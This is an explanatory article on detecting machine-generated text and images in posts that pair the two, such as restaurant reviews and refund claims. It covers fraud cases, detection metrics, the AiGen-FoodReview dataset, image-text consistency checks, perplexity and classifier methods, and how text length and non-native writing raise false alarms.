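# Detecting machine-generated content in posts that pair text with an image

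## What a detector of generated posts is asked to decide

A paired post is a text and an image shown together, such as a restaurant review with a photo of the meal, a refund request with a photo of the damage, or a news item with a photo of the event. The image usually serves as evidence for the text. AI models can now produce both in seconds, and detecting generated content in paired posts means judging whether a model produced the text and whether one produced the image.

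Husain (2026) reported on one such photo in *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*. A customer of Taho Avenue, a café in Dubai, asked for a refund on a delivery and sent a picture of overturned cups, a spilled drink and a takeaway bag covered in a sticky mess. The café said the customer had made the picture with AI. The order was for boba, the tapioca pearls in bubble tea, but the cups appeared to hold sago, a different starch. The writing on the cup sleeves did not match the café's branding, and the lids looked different from its usual ones. The café also tapes its cups shut, and asked how the drinks could have spilled that way. This is the café's account, but its details are specific enough to be persuasive.

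Almost none of those clues were in the photo alone, because the café also knew what had been ordered and which sleeves and tape it used. A program given only the photo would have had to find something wrong with the pixels. If it were also given the complaint, it could have flagged the sago, but only if the complaint mentioned boba.

### What the posts are for, and who fakes them

In *AI image tools*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, Jason Grunberg argues that shops ask for photos of damage because these used to be hard to fake. Grunberg is chief marketing officer of the fraud-prevention company Forter. Forging such a photo once took enough time, skill and money to put most customers off, but now it takes a single prompt. He describes organised rings that spread claims over many accounts and merchants, as well as ordinary shoppers who want to avoid the cost of a return or get a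 refund for something they broke themselves. Forter says it stopped one $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025 that used AI-altered pictures of damage to support refund requests. These pictures usually show modest damage, such as small cracks, dents or faulty components, and the rings resell the undamaged goods afterwards. Grunberg also cites a Merchant Risk Council finding that 57% of merchants saw refund and policy abuse rise over the past year, but that figure includes abuse that doesn't involve AI. Forter sells fraud prevention, so its account of the scale of the problem warrants some caution.

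The pattern turns up in many places. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that a pizzeria owner in Los Angeles stopped a customer from getting a full refund with a generated photo of a burnt pizza. In Britain, the food safety company Food Alert has seen doctored images of mould, undercooked meat and foreign objects, according to Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026). People there also use AI to write the complaints, so both the text and the image may be machine-generated.

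The most detailed accounts come from China, where China Daily (2025) described three sellers. A citrus shop in Jiaxing films every parcel before it leaves, but buyers kept sending photos of rotten, shrivelled or bug-filled fruit. The owner's daughter noticed a watermark-like trace in the corner of one photo. The platform rejected her complaint for lack of evidence, and its service centre said it could not tell whether the images were AI-generated. The orders came to less than 1,000 yuan (about $142), too little for a fraud case. A toy seller in Guangxi received a photo of a worn and dirty 50-yuan plush toy and ran it through an AI detection tool, which found signs of manipulation. The platform still sided with the buyer until the seller's story spread on social media. A crab seller in Suzhou paid out 195 yuan for six supposedly dead crabs, then noticed that the numbers of males and females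 differed between the buyer's photos and videos. Police found that the buyer had faked the video with AI, and the buyer spent eight days in detention.

Only the crab case ended in an official finding. The fruit photos are only suspected of being generated, and the evidence against the toy photo is the output of a tool with no reported error rate. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the problem had grown enough for Chinese authorities to launch their own detection tools. That report is an entry in an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated. None of these reports supports an estimate of how many refund claims use generated pictures.

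People fake reviews for other reasons. Reviews influence many purchases, and *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that people shared over 1 billion of them on Google Maps in 2025. Some companies generate customer reviews to sell their products, and the Ohio Attorney General warns that fraudulent websites use fake reviews to attract visitors and then steal their personal or financial data. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025) also mentions sellers who use AI images to suppress negative reviews, and Bellingcat's *Don't Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025) found generated pictures in product listings. A detector designed to catch only dishonest buyers would miss these fakes.

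### Terms and measures

A generator is an AI model that produces text or images. A detector is a program that estimates whether a generator produced a given post, or part of one. Text and images are two modalities, or kinds of content. A single-modality detector receives only the text or only the image, and a multimodal detector receives both.

Multimodal detectors rely on two further tools, embeddings and vision-language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or an image so that similar content lies close together. If the same model embeds a caption and a photo, software can measure how close their embeddings are. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so a moderator can use it to check whether the photo shows the dish that the review describes. Either tool can be used for a consistency check, which tests whether the image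 agrees with what the text says or implies.

Most detectors output a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a post is flagged. A lower threshold catches more generated posts but also flags more authentic ones. The usual measures all describe this trade-off, and a table of invented counts can define them. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 restaurant reviews with photos, of which 100 are generated.

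| | Generated posts | Authentic posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of generated posts that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic posts that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are in fact generated: 80 of 125, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that it gets right: 80 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

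F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to quote, but also the most likely to mislead. A program that flagged nothing would score 90% on these reviews. F1 avoids this problem because it does not count the 855 authentic posts that the detector correctly let through.

Precision depends heavily on how common generated posts are. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table, so at a fixed threshold they don't change when only the proportion of generated posts does. If the 100 generated posts were among 10,000 reviews instead of 1,000, the same detector would still flag 80 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 authentic ones, and precision would drop to about 14%. A restaurant owner can therefore learn very little about the flag on a particular review from a precision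 figure measured on a test set with equal numbers of generated and authentic posts.

### The cases a detector may meet

A post's text and image each have their own origin, and they can agree or disagree, so the two columns in the counts above oversimplify. The table lists seven combinations and where signs of each could appear, but it doesn't show whether software can find them.

| Case | Signs in the text | Signs in the image | Signs in how the two agree |
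|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic text and photo | None; any flag is an error | None; any flag is an error | Usually none, though honest people also post loosely related pictures |
| Authentic photo with a false caption | None in the style, if a person wrote it; the claim itself may be implausible | None; the camera recorded a real scene | Yes, if the photo shows something at odds with the caption; often no, if only the date or place is wrong |
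| Generated text with an authentic photo | Yes | None | Sometimes, if the text describes dishes or details that the photo contradicts |
| Human text with a generated photo | None in the style | Yes | Sometimes, if the generator got a detail of the story wrong |
| Text and photo both generated to match | Yes | Yes | Few or none; the maker wanted them to agree |
| Authentic photo edited in one place | None in the style, if a person wrote it | Yes, but mainly in the edited patch | Rarely; the edit exists to support the text |
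| Real experience reworded by AI, with an authentic photo | Yes | None | None; the meal took place and the photo shows it |

Each type of detector misses some posts. One that receives only text cannot catch a human-written complaint with a generated photo. The complaint to the Dubai café would be an example if the customer typed the message and the photo was generated, as the café believed. A detector that receives only images will miss generated reviews that come with a real picture of the restaurant. Checking whether the text and image are consistent catches some of the posts that both detectors miss, especially real photos with false captions, but it is weakest when someone has generated both the text and the image from the same story.

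An overall verdict of "generated" or "authentic" fits an edited photo badly. A buyer can photograph a real loaf on a real kitchen table and add only a patch of mould, leaving most of the picture authentic, including the lighting and the clutter. The plush toy in Guangxi may have been such a case, since the tool reported signs of manipulation in the photo, which is a weaker finding than that a model generated the whole image.

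Some evidence lies outside all three columns. An old photo with a new caption may have earlier copies online, and Bellingcat's guide recommends looking for them with a reverse image search. The citrus seller had packing videos, and Taho Avenue had its own sleeves to compare with the picture. A platform that wants its detector to catch such cases has to supply the order, the listing or the photo's history along with the post.

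A detector may judge the text and the image separately, but a platform often acts on the whole post. Under its *Maps user-generated content policy*, Google generally removes a full post, such as a photo with a review attached, even if only one part breaks the rules. On that approach, a post counts as generated if either its text or its image is, so a wrong verdict on the photo also removes an honest review. Identifying the part that triggered the flag still helps, because a reviewer who appeals needs to know what to contest.

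### Generated, false and deceptive

A detector of generated posts has to decide whether a model generated a post. That is a separate question from whether the post is false, such as whether the drink really spilled or the pizza was burnt, and from whether someone meant to deceive. People often confuse these questions. For example, the Ohio Attorney General's advice on reviews is headed "How to spot AI-generated (or fake) reviews", as if the two were the same, and it lists vague praise without specifics as a sign, though plenty of real customers write that kind of praise.

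For example, a diner whose dinner came late and cold might type a few notes about it, have a chatbot turn them into three paragraphs, and post those with a photo of the plate. The post is generated because a model produced the text. The diner did not mean to deceive anyone, and nothing in the post is false, provided the chatbot added nothing to the notes.

Review platforms disagree about what to do with this diner. The 2024 version of Yelp's *Content Guidelines* tells reviewers not to use AI tools to create reviews, "including using such tools to draft or revise", and to share only their own photos. Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI-assisted reviews as long as they reflect a genuine experience, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, from December 2024. The British consumer organisation Which? takes a similar position, defining a fake review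 by the reviewer's lack of first-hand experience, regardless of authorship. Yelp cites a YouGov survey in which 88% of people who read reviews said that platforms should not allow AI-generated ones. But "AI-generated review" covers both an invented dinner and a polished account of a real one, and readers probably don't mind both equally.

The disagreement changes the detector's measured performance. In the example of 1,000 reviews, suppose that the 100 generated posts all describe meals that nobody ate. Suppose also that 50 of the 900 posts counted as authentic are honest reviews that diners ran through a chatbot, and that these account for 30 of the detector's 45 false alarms. Those 30 flags are errors under the Amazon and Trustpilot policy but hits under Yelp's, which also counts the 20 reworded reviews that the detector didn't flag as misses.

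| Measure | Reworded reviews allowed | Reworded reviews banned |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% (80 of 100) | 73% (110 of 150) |
| False-positive rate | 5% (45 of 900) | 1.8% (15 of 850) |
| Precision | 64% (80 of 125) | 88% (110 of 125) |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The detector and its 125 flags stay the same, but changing the labels raises its precision from mediocre to good. Anyone comparing two published detectors therefore needs to know how each test labelled AI-assisted writing before interpreting the scores.

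It also helps in interpreting platforms' announcements. In February 2026 Yelp reported that its automated systems had filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025. That figure is the total of the table's top row, hits plus false alarms, so neither recall nor precision can be calculated from it. Even a perfect audit of those reviews would produce different error rates under Yelp's rule than under Amazon's.

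A post can also be false without being generated, as with a miscaptioned image, which is an authentic image presented with text that misstates what, where or when it shows. Suppose someone posts a 2019 photo of a flooded street during this week's storm and says it shows the town that morning. The post is false, though no generator was used. Whether it is deceptive depends on who posted it, since the first person to attach the caption may have known it was wrong, while those who passed it on may have believed it. A detector of generated content is correct to let this post through. But a newsroom that bought the detector to keep false pictures off its pages would be right to consider this a failure, because it needed to know whether the post was true.

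Authentic pictures also appear with false text outside the news, in reviews and refund claims. Google's *Local Guides community guidelines*, which cover volunteer contributors to Google Maps, require contributions to be based on real experiences and ban copied or stolen photos, most of which were taken with a camera rather than generated. In a refund claim, a shopper who dropped a new vase might send a genuine photo of the pieces and say it arrived broken.

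In refund claims, the three questions are nearly the same, because a photo sent as proof of damage has no honest reason to be generated. They can still have different answers. Suppose a drink spilled, the customer threw the cups away, and the delivery app then demanded a picture. A customer who generates one has faked the evidence for a true complaint. Even if a detector correctly flags the photo as generated, the shop would be wrong to take that as proof that nothing spilled.

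Intent is even harder to infer from a post. Grunberg would look for it in account age, device behaviour, transaction history and patterns of claims across merchants, because forty similar suspicious photos may indicate a fraud ring even though one alone may mean little. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told China Daily that platforms need not verify every piece of evidence thoroughly, since they know nothing about the transaction, but should warn the merchant when an image shows clear signs of AI generation. The software would then only have to judge whether the image was AI-generated, and the seller, who knows what went into the parcel, would assess the claim.

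## Why a generated image fits the text beside it

Image generators draw what their prompts describe, so the text and image in a fully generated post often match better than those in a genuine one. A mismatch, such as a photo of sago beside a review of a boba order, is therefore weaker evidence of fakery than it may seem. The documentation for a 2024 dataset of restaurant reviews shows, step by step, how generated posts come to match so closely.

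### Making the AiGen-FoodReview dataset

In *AiGen-FoodReview*, Gambetti and Han (2024) started with 447,377 English-language Yelp reviews of New York restaurants. They kept only reviews that came with a photo and whose writers had "elite" status, a badge Yelp gives to consistent contributors, because they thought these reviews were the least likely to be fake. If a review had several photos, they picked one at random. That left 21,143 reviews, which they split at random into 10,143 authentic examples and 11,000 from which to generate fakes. Without the split, some generated reviews would have been rewrites of authentic ones in the same dataset, and the resemblance could have skewed a detector's training.

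Gambetti and Han made each fake in two steps. First they gave GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, a restaurant's name and the full text of a real review, and asked it to write a review "based on these notes". Then they gave the new review to DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, as its prompt. DALL-E 2 never received the real review or the diner's photo. The newer DALL-E 3 was available, but it cost 2.5 times as much per image, and in 30 side-by-side comparisons they found its pictures more cartoonish.

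OpenAI's content filter blocked 999 of the 11,000 image requests, which left 10,001 generated pairs. With the authentic pairs, the total is 20,144, as in Gambetti and Han's published abstract. An earlier version has 21,143, which is the number of source reviews.

Each generated review started from notes on what was probably a real meal, so the text is more like a diner's account reworded by a chatbot than an invented dinner. The picture is linked to the meal only through the text. Detectors trained on these pairs reached about 99% accuracy, which the section on testing examines.

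The whole exercise was cheap. Language models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and the average request used 188 tokens of input and 157 of output:

Text: 11,000 × (188 × $0.01 + 157 × $0.03) / 1,000 ≈ $72

Images: 11,000 × $0.016 = $176

The total of $248 comes to about 2.3 cents per attempt, or 2.5 cents per pair kept. (The paper's cost formula prints $0.16 per image, but its total uses the correct $0.016.)

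Gambetti and Han compare their costs with $18 for a fake review written by a person. That price comes from Walsh's 2021 investigation for Which?, *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon marketplace*. Walsh posed as a seller and found a German company offering Amazon reviews at about £13 each, or £8,000 for 1,000. A generated pair costs about two cents, so a single bought review costs about 800 times as much, and one bought in bulk nearly 500 times as much. These ratios overstate the saving, because the two cents covers only the text and image, while the £13 also paid for a person with an Amazon account to post the review. Many of the sites that Walsh joined also had reviewers order the product first so that they would appear as "verified" buyers.

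### Agreement by construction

An image generator samples from a distribution conditioned on its prompt, which means that pictures fitting the words are likely to come out and others are not. If the review praises squid-ink pasta, most samples will show black pasta. An honest reviewer's photo has a looser connection to the text, because both come from the same visit but neither comes from the other. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the two cases are roughly:

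Authentic: P(text, photo | visit) = P(text | visit) × P(photo | visit)

Generated: P(text, image) = P(text) × P(image | text)

A real diner may photograph the doorway while waiting for a table and then write three paragraphs about the duck. The photo and the review are both true, but they have little in common. When the image is generated, the text is the generator's only guide to what the picture should show.

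The formula for authentic posts is idealised, because reviewers sometimes write with the photo in mind. Ceylan and Diehl (2026), in *Redundancy in Visual-Verbal Word of Mouth*, analysed more than 6.9 million restaurant reviews from Yelp and TripAdvisor and found slightly more visual language in those with photos. They also ran an experiment in which some people chose a photo before writing a review and others chose it afterwards. Other people rated the reviews as more visual when the photo was chosen first (4.28 against 3.87 on a nine-point scale), except when the instructions also told the writers to impress their readers.

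Elite Yelp reviewers describe what is in their photos more than other reviewers do. Judges rated the overlap between text and photos at 5.77 out of 9 for elite reviews and 5.30 for the rest. Every authentic pair in AiGen-FoodReview comes from an elite reviewer, so its text and photo may agree somewhat better than those of ordinary Yelp posts. However, the dataset keeps only one randomly chosen photo per review, which lowers the agreement. *Words Meet Photos* (Ceylan, Diehl and Proserpio, 2023) reports an average of 2.46 photos per review among Yelp reviews that had any, so the dataset often dropped pictures of dishes that the text describes. One of the paper's examples of a mismatch is a review about coffee with a photo of a croissant.

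Ceylan and colleagues also measured how well authentic reviews match their photos. They labeled the objects in each photo with Google software, turned the labels and the review into embeddings, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. This is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across 1.4 million reviews, the mean was 0.21 and the standard deviation was 0.11. Authentic reviews evidently vary a lot, and many score close to zero.

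Image generators are designed to produce pictures that match their prompts, which makes the image in a generated post more likely to fit its text. CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and texts in one shared space, is commonly used to check whether the two are consistent. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind DALL-E 2, notes that researchers had already used CLIP extensively to steer image generators towards their prompts. DALL-E 2 also generates its pictures from CLIP embeddings. Using CLIP to check a DALL-E 2 picture against its prompt therefore tests for a match that the generator's design already favours.

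A generated picture can closely match the review that served as its prompt, even though *Leveraging Hierarchical Image-Text Misalignment for Universal Fake Image Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generated images align worse with their captions than real photos do. In that study, a captioning model writes a description of each image, and the detector compares the image with that description instead of with text that someone posted. The result therefore concerns how well a machine can describe a picture. The paper also remarks that text-to-image models draw only the objects named in the prompt, which is one reason the picture and the review match so closely.

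### A similarity rule that flags the wrong posts

Suppose a platform scores how well each review matches its photo and flags posts that score below 0.20. In this example, which uses invented numbers, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for authentic pairs, and a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.04 for generated pairs.

The threshold is then 0.8 standard deviations below the authentic mean and 2.5 below the generated one. The rule flags about 21% of authentic pairs and 0.6% of generated ones. Among 1,000 reviews of which 100 are generated, it would flag about 191 authentic reviews and, on average, less than one generated review. Picking reviews at random would do much better, since one in ten would be generated. A stricter threshold doesn't help either. At 0.15, the rule flags 3.6% of authentic pairs but only about one in 11,000 generated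 pairs.

Measured CLIP scores suggest that the example's invented scores are on a realistic scale, though its mean for generated pairs may be a little high. *MiraGe* (2025) reports average scores between 0.262 and 0.272 for three image models, comparing 1,000 images from each with their prompts. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) reports a mean of 0.178 for 22,200 deliberately mismatched pairs of descriptions and generated pictures, less than 0.1 below the averages for matched pairs. If the generated mean in the example drops to 0.27, the rule still flags far fewer generated pairs (4%) than authentic ones (21%).

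These scores are also crude when the text is long. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, about half of an average generated review in AiGen-FoodReview. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had people choose which of two images better followed the long prompt used to make both. CLIP's scores favored the image people chose 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. CLIP scores for full-length reviews would therefore be noisier than the example assumes. That noise could blur the difference between the two groups, but it is no reason to expect generated posts to score lower. The opposite rule, which treats unusually close agreement as suspicious, has its own problems and belongs with the methods for checking whether text and image agree.

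### Where the fit breaks

DALL-E 2 accepts at most 1,000 characters, so Gambetti and Han cut longer reviews to that length. They don't report how many they cut. Their average reading time for a generated review, 11.96 seconds at 14.69 milliseconds per character, implies an average length of about 810 characters, with a standard deviation of about 300. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, around a quarter of the prompts were cut. A dessert mentioned only in the last sentence of such a review had no influence on the image.

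The other visible failure is that the filter blocked 9% of the image requests, although the texts were restaurant reviews. The paper doesn't report what triggered it, and the dataset omits those reviews. Someone trying to deceive a platform would more likely reword the prompt, switch to another generator or attach a real photo from elsewhere. Such a photo isn't generated from the text, so it may not match, and a consistency check has a better chance of detecting the post.

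### How closely newer image models follow a prompt

DALL-E 2's prompt limit is a poor guide to current tools because the model dates from 2022. *LongT2IBench* (2025) attributes the difficulty with long prompts to image models that read text through CLIP, which has a token limit. Newer designs can take prompts well beyond that limit. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 13 image models on 200 prompts averaging more than 250 words, and fifteen annotators compared the results in pairs. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 ranked highest, well ahead of the rest. The ranking doesn't show how many details even these three got right, but a typical review is a much easier prompt than the ones in this test, since the average Yelp review in Ceylan and Diehl's data has 97 words.

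Lettering took longer to improve. In April 2026, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* still called it the weakest area for nearly all the models that researchers had evaluated, and reported that every system got worse as the number of separate pieces of text in the picture grew. This matters for paired posts because menus, shop signs and receipts consist of many small pieces of text, and misspelled signs used to be one of the easiest ways to spot a generated image.

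By October 2026 the best models had largely overcome this. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests 24 kinds of image, including signs, menus, receipts and invoices. Each prompt gives the exact wording for 4 to 12 places in the image. The English prompts ask for an average of about 490 characters at the easiest of three levels and about 2,390 at the hardest. A vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 100, mostly on whether the text is correct, complete and legible. The table shows some of the results; the overall score averages the English and Chinese scores.

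| Image model | Overall | English, easiest level | English, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.35 | 99.73 | 99.36 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 | 98.82 | 96.82 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 57.96 | 97.28 | 77.21 |
| GPT Image 1 | 37.91 | 75.81 | 37.92 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base (open) | 77.89 | 84.16 | 57.67 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open) | 67.96 | 86.50 | 42.86 |
| Z-Image-Base (open) | 61.92 | 82.92 | 26.34 |

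GPT Image 1 was among the leaders on Wang and colleagues' long descriptions but does badly here, so following a description of a scene and spelling the words on a menu correctly are partly separate skills. Poor results on Chinese text also account for much of its low overall score. Even the models in the lower half of the table do reasonably well on short English text.

The scores in *UltraText Bench* come from a model, so a score of 99 does not mean that 99% of the characters are right. The paper publishes no figures on how well that model agrees with human judges. The model gave full marks to a GPT Image 2 picture with visibly deformed letters, and scored another picture at zero for accuracy although related text was plainly readable. The remaining errors in GPT Image 2's pictures include a shampoo bottle without its product name, malformed letters in the heading of a street notice, and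 a plate with opening hours on the wrong side of a shopfront. A moderator who zooms in may find these errors, but they are a poor basis for a detector because many generated pictures won't have them.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, still struggle with dense text. They may appeal to people who want to avoid a company's content filter, so garbled small print remains a useful clue when it appears. Filters may also block fewer images than they used to. GPT Image 2 refused only 5 of the 1,728 images in this test, though the prompts were different from restaurant reviews.

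### Facts about the real place

Following a prompt more closely doesn't help an image generator depict facts the prompt leaves out. In AiGen-FoodReview, information about the meal passed from the diner to the original review, then to GPT-4-Turbo's version, then to the picture. Each step could lose details or add invented ones, but none could recover what the diner had left out. If the review mentioned ramen but not the red counter it was served on, DALL-E 2 had to invent a counter. It might have learned the look of a famous restaurant in training, but it was unlikely to have learned that of an ordinary one in Queens, so the picture could match every sentence of the review and still show a room that doesn't exist.

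To fake a photo from Taho Avenue, a forger has to know the branding on its cup sleeves. A model that draws lettering more sharply still needs to be given the right details, and *UltraText Bench* doesn't test whether a model knows them, because it supplies every word it asks the model to draw. Someone faking a receipt has to supply the prices, order number and layout or let the model make them up, and the restaurant can check all of these against its records. Editing a real photo is safer for the forger, because only the added part can contain mistakes about the place.

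## Checking the text alone

When a generator has made the photo from the review, the two usually agree, so any evidence has to come from the text or the image on its own. Checking the text takes less computation. The two main methods are scoring how predictable the words are to a language model and training a classifier on texts whose origin is known. A third method, measuring readability and style, takes little computation and is usually combined with one of the others.

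### Scoring how predictable the words are

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, usually from among the likely ones. People choose unlikely words more often. A detector uses this difference by running the text through a language model and recording the probability of each word given the words before it. This model does not have to be the one that wrote the text.

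Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. For a text of n words, w₁ to wₙ:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)])

If the model gives the words in the review "The food was great" probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.20, their logarithms are −2.303, −2.996, −0.916 and −1.609. These add up to −7.824 and average −1.956, so the perplexity is exp(1.956), or about 7.1. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely words each time. Changing the last word to "lukewarm", with a probability of 0.002, about triples the perplexity, to 22.4.

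The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. The commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as how much the surprise varies across the text. Newer research methods are designed to account for text that would be predictable whoever wrote it. DetectGPT compares a passage's probability with that of slightly altered versions, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two language models. Researchers call these methods zero-shot because they need no labelled examples.

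### Learning from labelled examples

To train a classifier, a developer collects human-written and machine-generated texts, labels them, and adjusts a model until its output separates the two groups. The developer then sets a threshold and measures the errors on texts the model has not seen. Many researchers start from RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text, and train it further on their own examples. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are also trained classifiers.

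A classifier can pick up patterns that perplexity misses, but some of these will be specific to the generators in its training data. A RoBERTa detector trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, does little better than chance on restaurant reviews from 2025 models. *Can You Really Trust That Review?* (Agrahari et al., 2025) proposes a classifier that learns to recognise the text of different language models from only a few labelled examples of each, but someone still has to notice that a new generator is in use and collect the examples.

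Style features need much less computing. Santos and Antonio (2025), in *Improving trust in online reviews*, took 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and had four AI tools write about as many fakes. A classifier that used only weighted word counts classified 91.8% of reviews correctly. Adding readability scores, sentiment and counts of features such as contractions and adjectives raised that to 95.0%. Their final version had a recall of 93.3% and a precision of 95.2%, or about 7 false alarms among 170 genuine reviews (4%). That is a good result for such simple tools, but the genuine reviews date from 2013 or earlier, so the classifier may partly have learned how hotel reviews have changed since then.

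### How the noise falls with length

Reviews are short. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products averaged 30 words per review, and a tenth had fewer than four words. News captions are often a single sentence.

Perplexity is calculated from the average surprise of a text's words, so it is noisy for short texts. A word's surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the language model assigns to it. If surprise has a standard deviation of σ from word to word, and the words are roughly independent, the average over n words has a standard deviation of about σ/√n. Halving the noise therefore requires a text four times as long.

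In this invented example, surprise averages 3.4 in human reviews and 2.8 in generated ones, with σ = 2.5 for both. It shows how quickly the two groups begin to overlap as reviews get shorter. The third column resets the threshold at each length to keep false alarms at 5%. The last column uses a fixed threshold of 3.1, halfway between the two averages.

| Length | Noise in the average | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | False-positive rate at a fixed threshold |
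|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 0.46 | 37% | 26% |
| 97 words (average Yelp review) | 0.25 | 76% | 12% |
| 500 words | 0.11 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

A threshold that works well on essays would therefore wrongly flag a quarter of 30-word reviews. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real detectors, where scores for human text spread out as the text gets shorter, so false alarms rise sharply if the average score stays the same. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different lengths, and a verdict of "not enough text" when a detector would catch too few generated passages to be useful. That verdict would be common on a platform full of 30-word reviews, but it is better than a guess.

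The cleanest way to test how length affects detection is to shorten the same texts, which keeps the topic and writer constant. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays of about 300 words to 50 in steps. Every detector got worse, though a RoBERTa classifier declined the least. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it correctly identified as human averaged 421. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

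Differences in text length also undermine one estimate of how many Amazon reviews are AI-generated. In *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, Loke and GC trained a classifier on perplexity, repetition, diversity of phrasing and parts of speech. It was 98.5% accurate on a balanced set of Amazon reviews in which GPT-3.5 had written all the fakes. They then ran it on 1,200 recent Amazon reviews and estimated that almost 10% were AI-generated. But the training reviews averaged 144 words and all had more than 33, while the recent ones averaged 59. Nobody knows which of the recent reviews were generated, so some of that 10% may be false alarms on short text.

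### Stock phrases, second languages and polished drafts

More text averages out the noise from individual word choices, but not a writer's habits. Thousands of real diners have written something like "Great food, friendly service, will definitely be back," which is highly predictable. People writing in a second language also tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity.

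The best-known evidence on second-language writers is a 2023 test of seven detectors, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes as a chapter. They wrongly flagged as machine-generated more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. The false alarms fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native.

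Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 older and newer detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to about 100% for detectors based on plain word probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the manuscripts. After human editors polished them, its rate rose to 32%, while the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%. A platform evidently can't correct for non-native writing with a single adjustment. The test also can't show that Binoculars is a good detector, since a program that never flagged anything would score 0% too.

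These manuscripts had a median length of 950 words, so the figures don't apply to reviews, nearly all of which are under 300 words. The problem may be worse in reviews. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, though this is the company's account of its own product.

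Honest reviewers also use AI to translate or tidy up what they wrote. Santos and Antonio warn that their classifier could flag such reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector for academic peer reviews, is trained to treat them as a separate class, and it labels fewer than 3.5% of AI-polished human reviews as AI-generated. It works partly because AI reviews of the same paper tend to make the same points. A similar comparison might be possible for a restaurant with forty reviews, but restaurant reviews contain far less argument than peer reviews. Yelp's rules also ban AI-polished reviews, so a low rate of flagging them would not count as success on every platform.

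### Tests on reviews and social media posts

The most useful test of commercial detectors on reviews is Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). It used 200 Amazon reviews (averaging 80 words) and 100 restaurant reviews (averaging 133 words) from before 2020, along with longer texts. Four 2025 language models wrote counterparts of similar length. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate ("false alarms") and the share of generated reviews it missed, as a range over the four generators.

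| Reviews | Pangram: false alarms | Pangram: missed | GPTZero: false alarms | GPTZero: missed | Originality.ai: false alarms | Originality.ai: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| Restaurant | 0.8% | 0–2% | 1.0% | 2–7% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| Amazon, under 50 words | 1.9% | 0–1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13% | – | – |
| Restaurant, under 50 words | 2.5% | 0–6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7–20% | – | – |

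Originality.ai refused to score some of the shortest texts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison.

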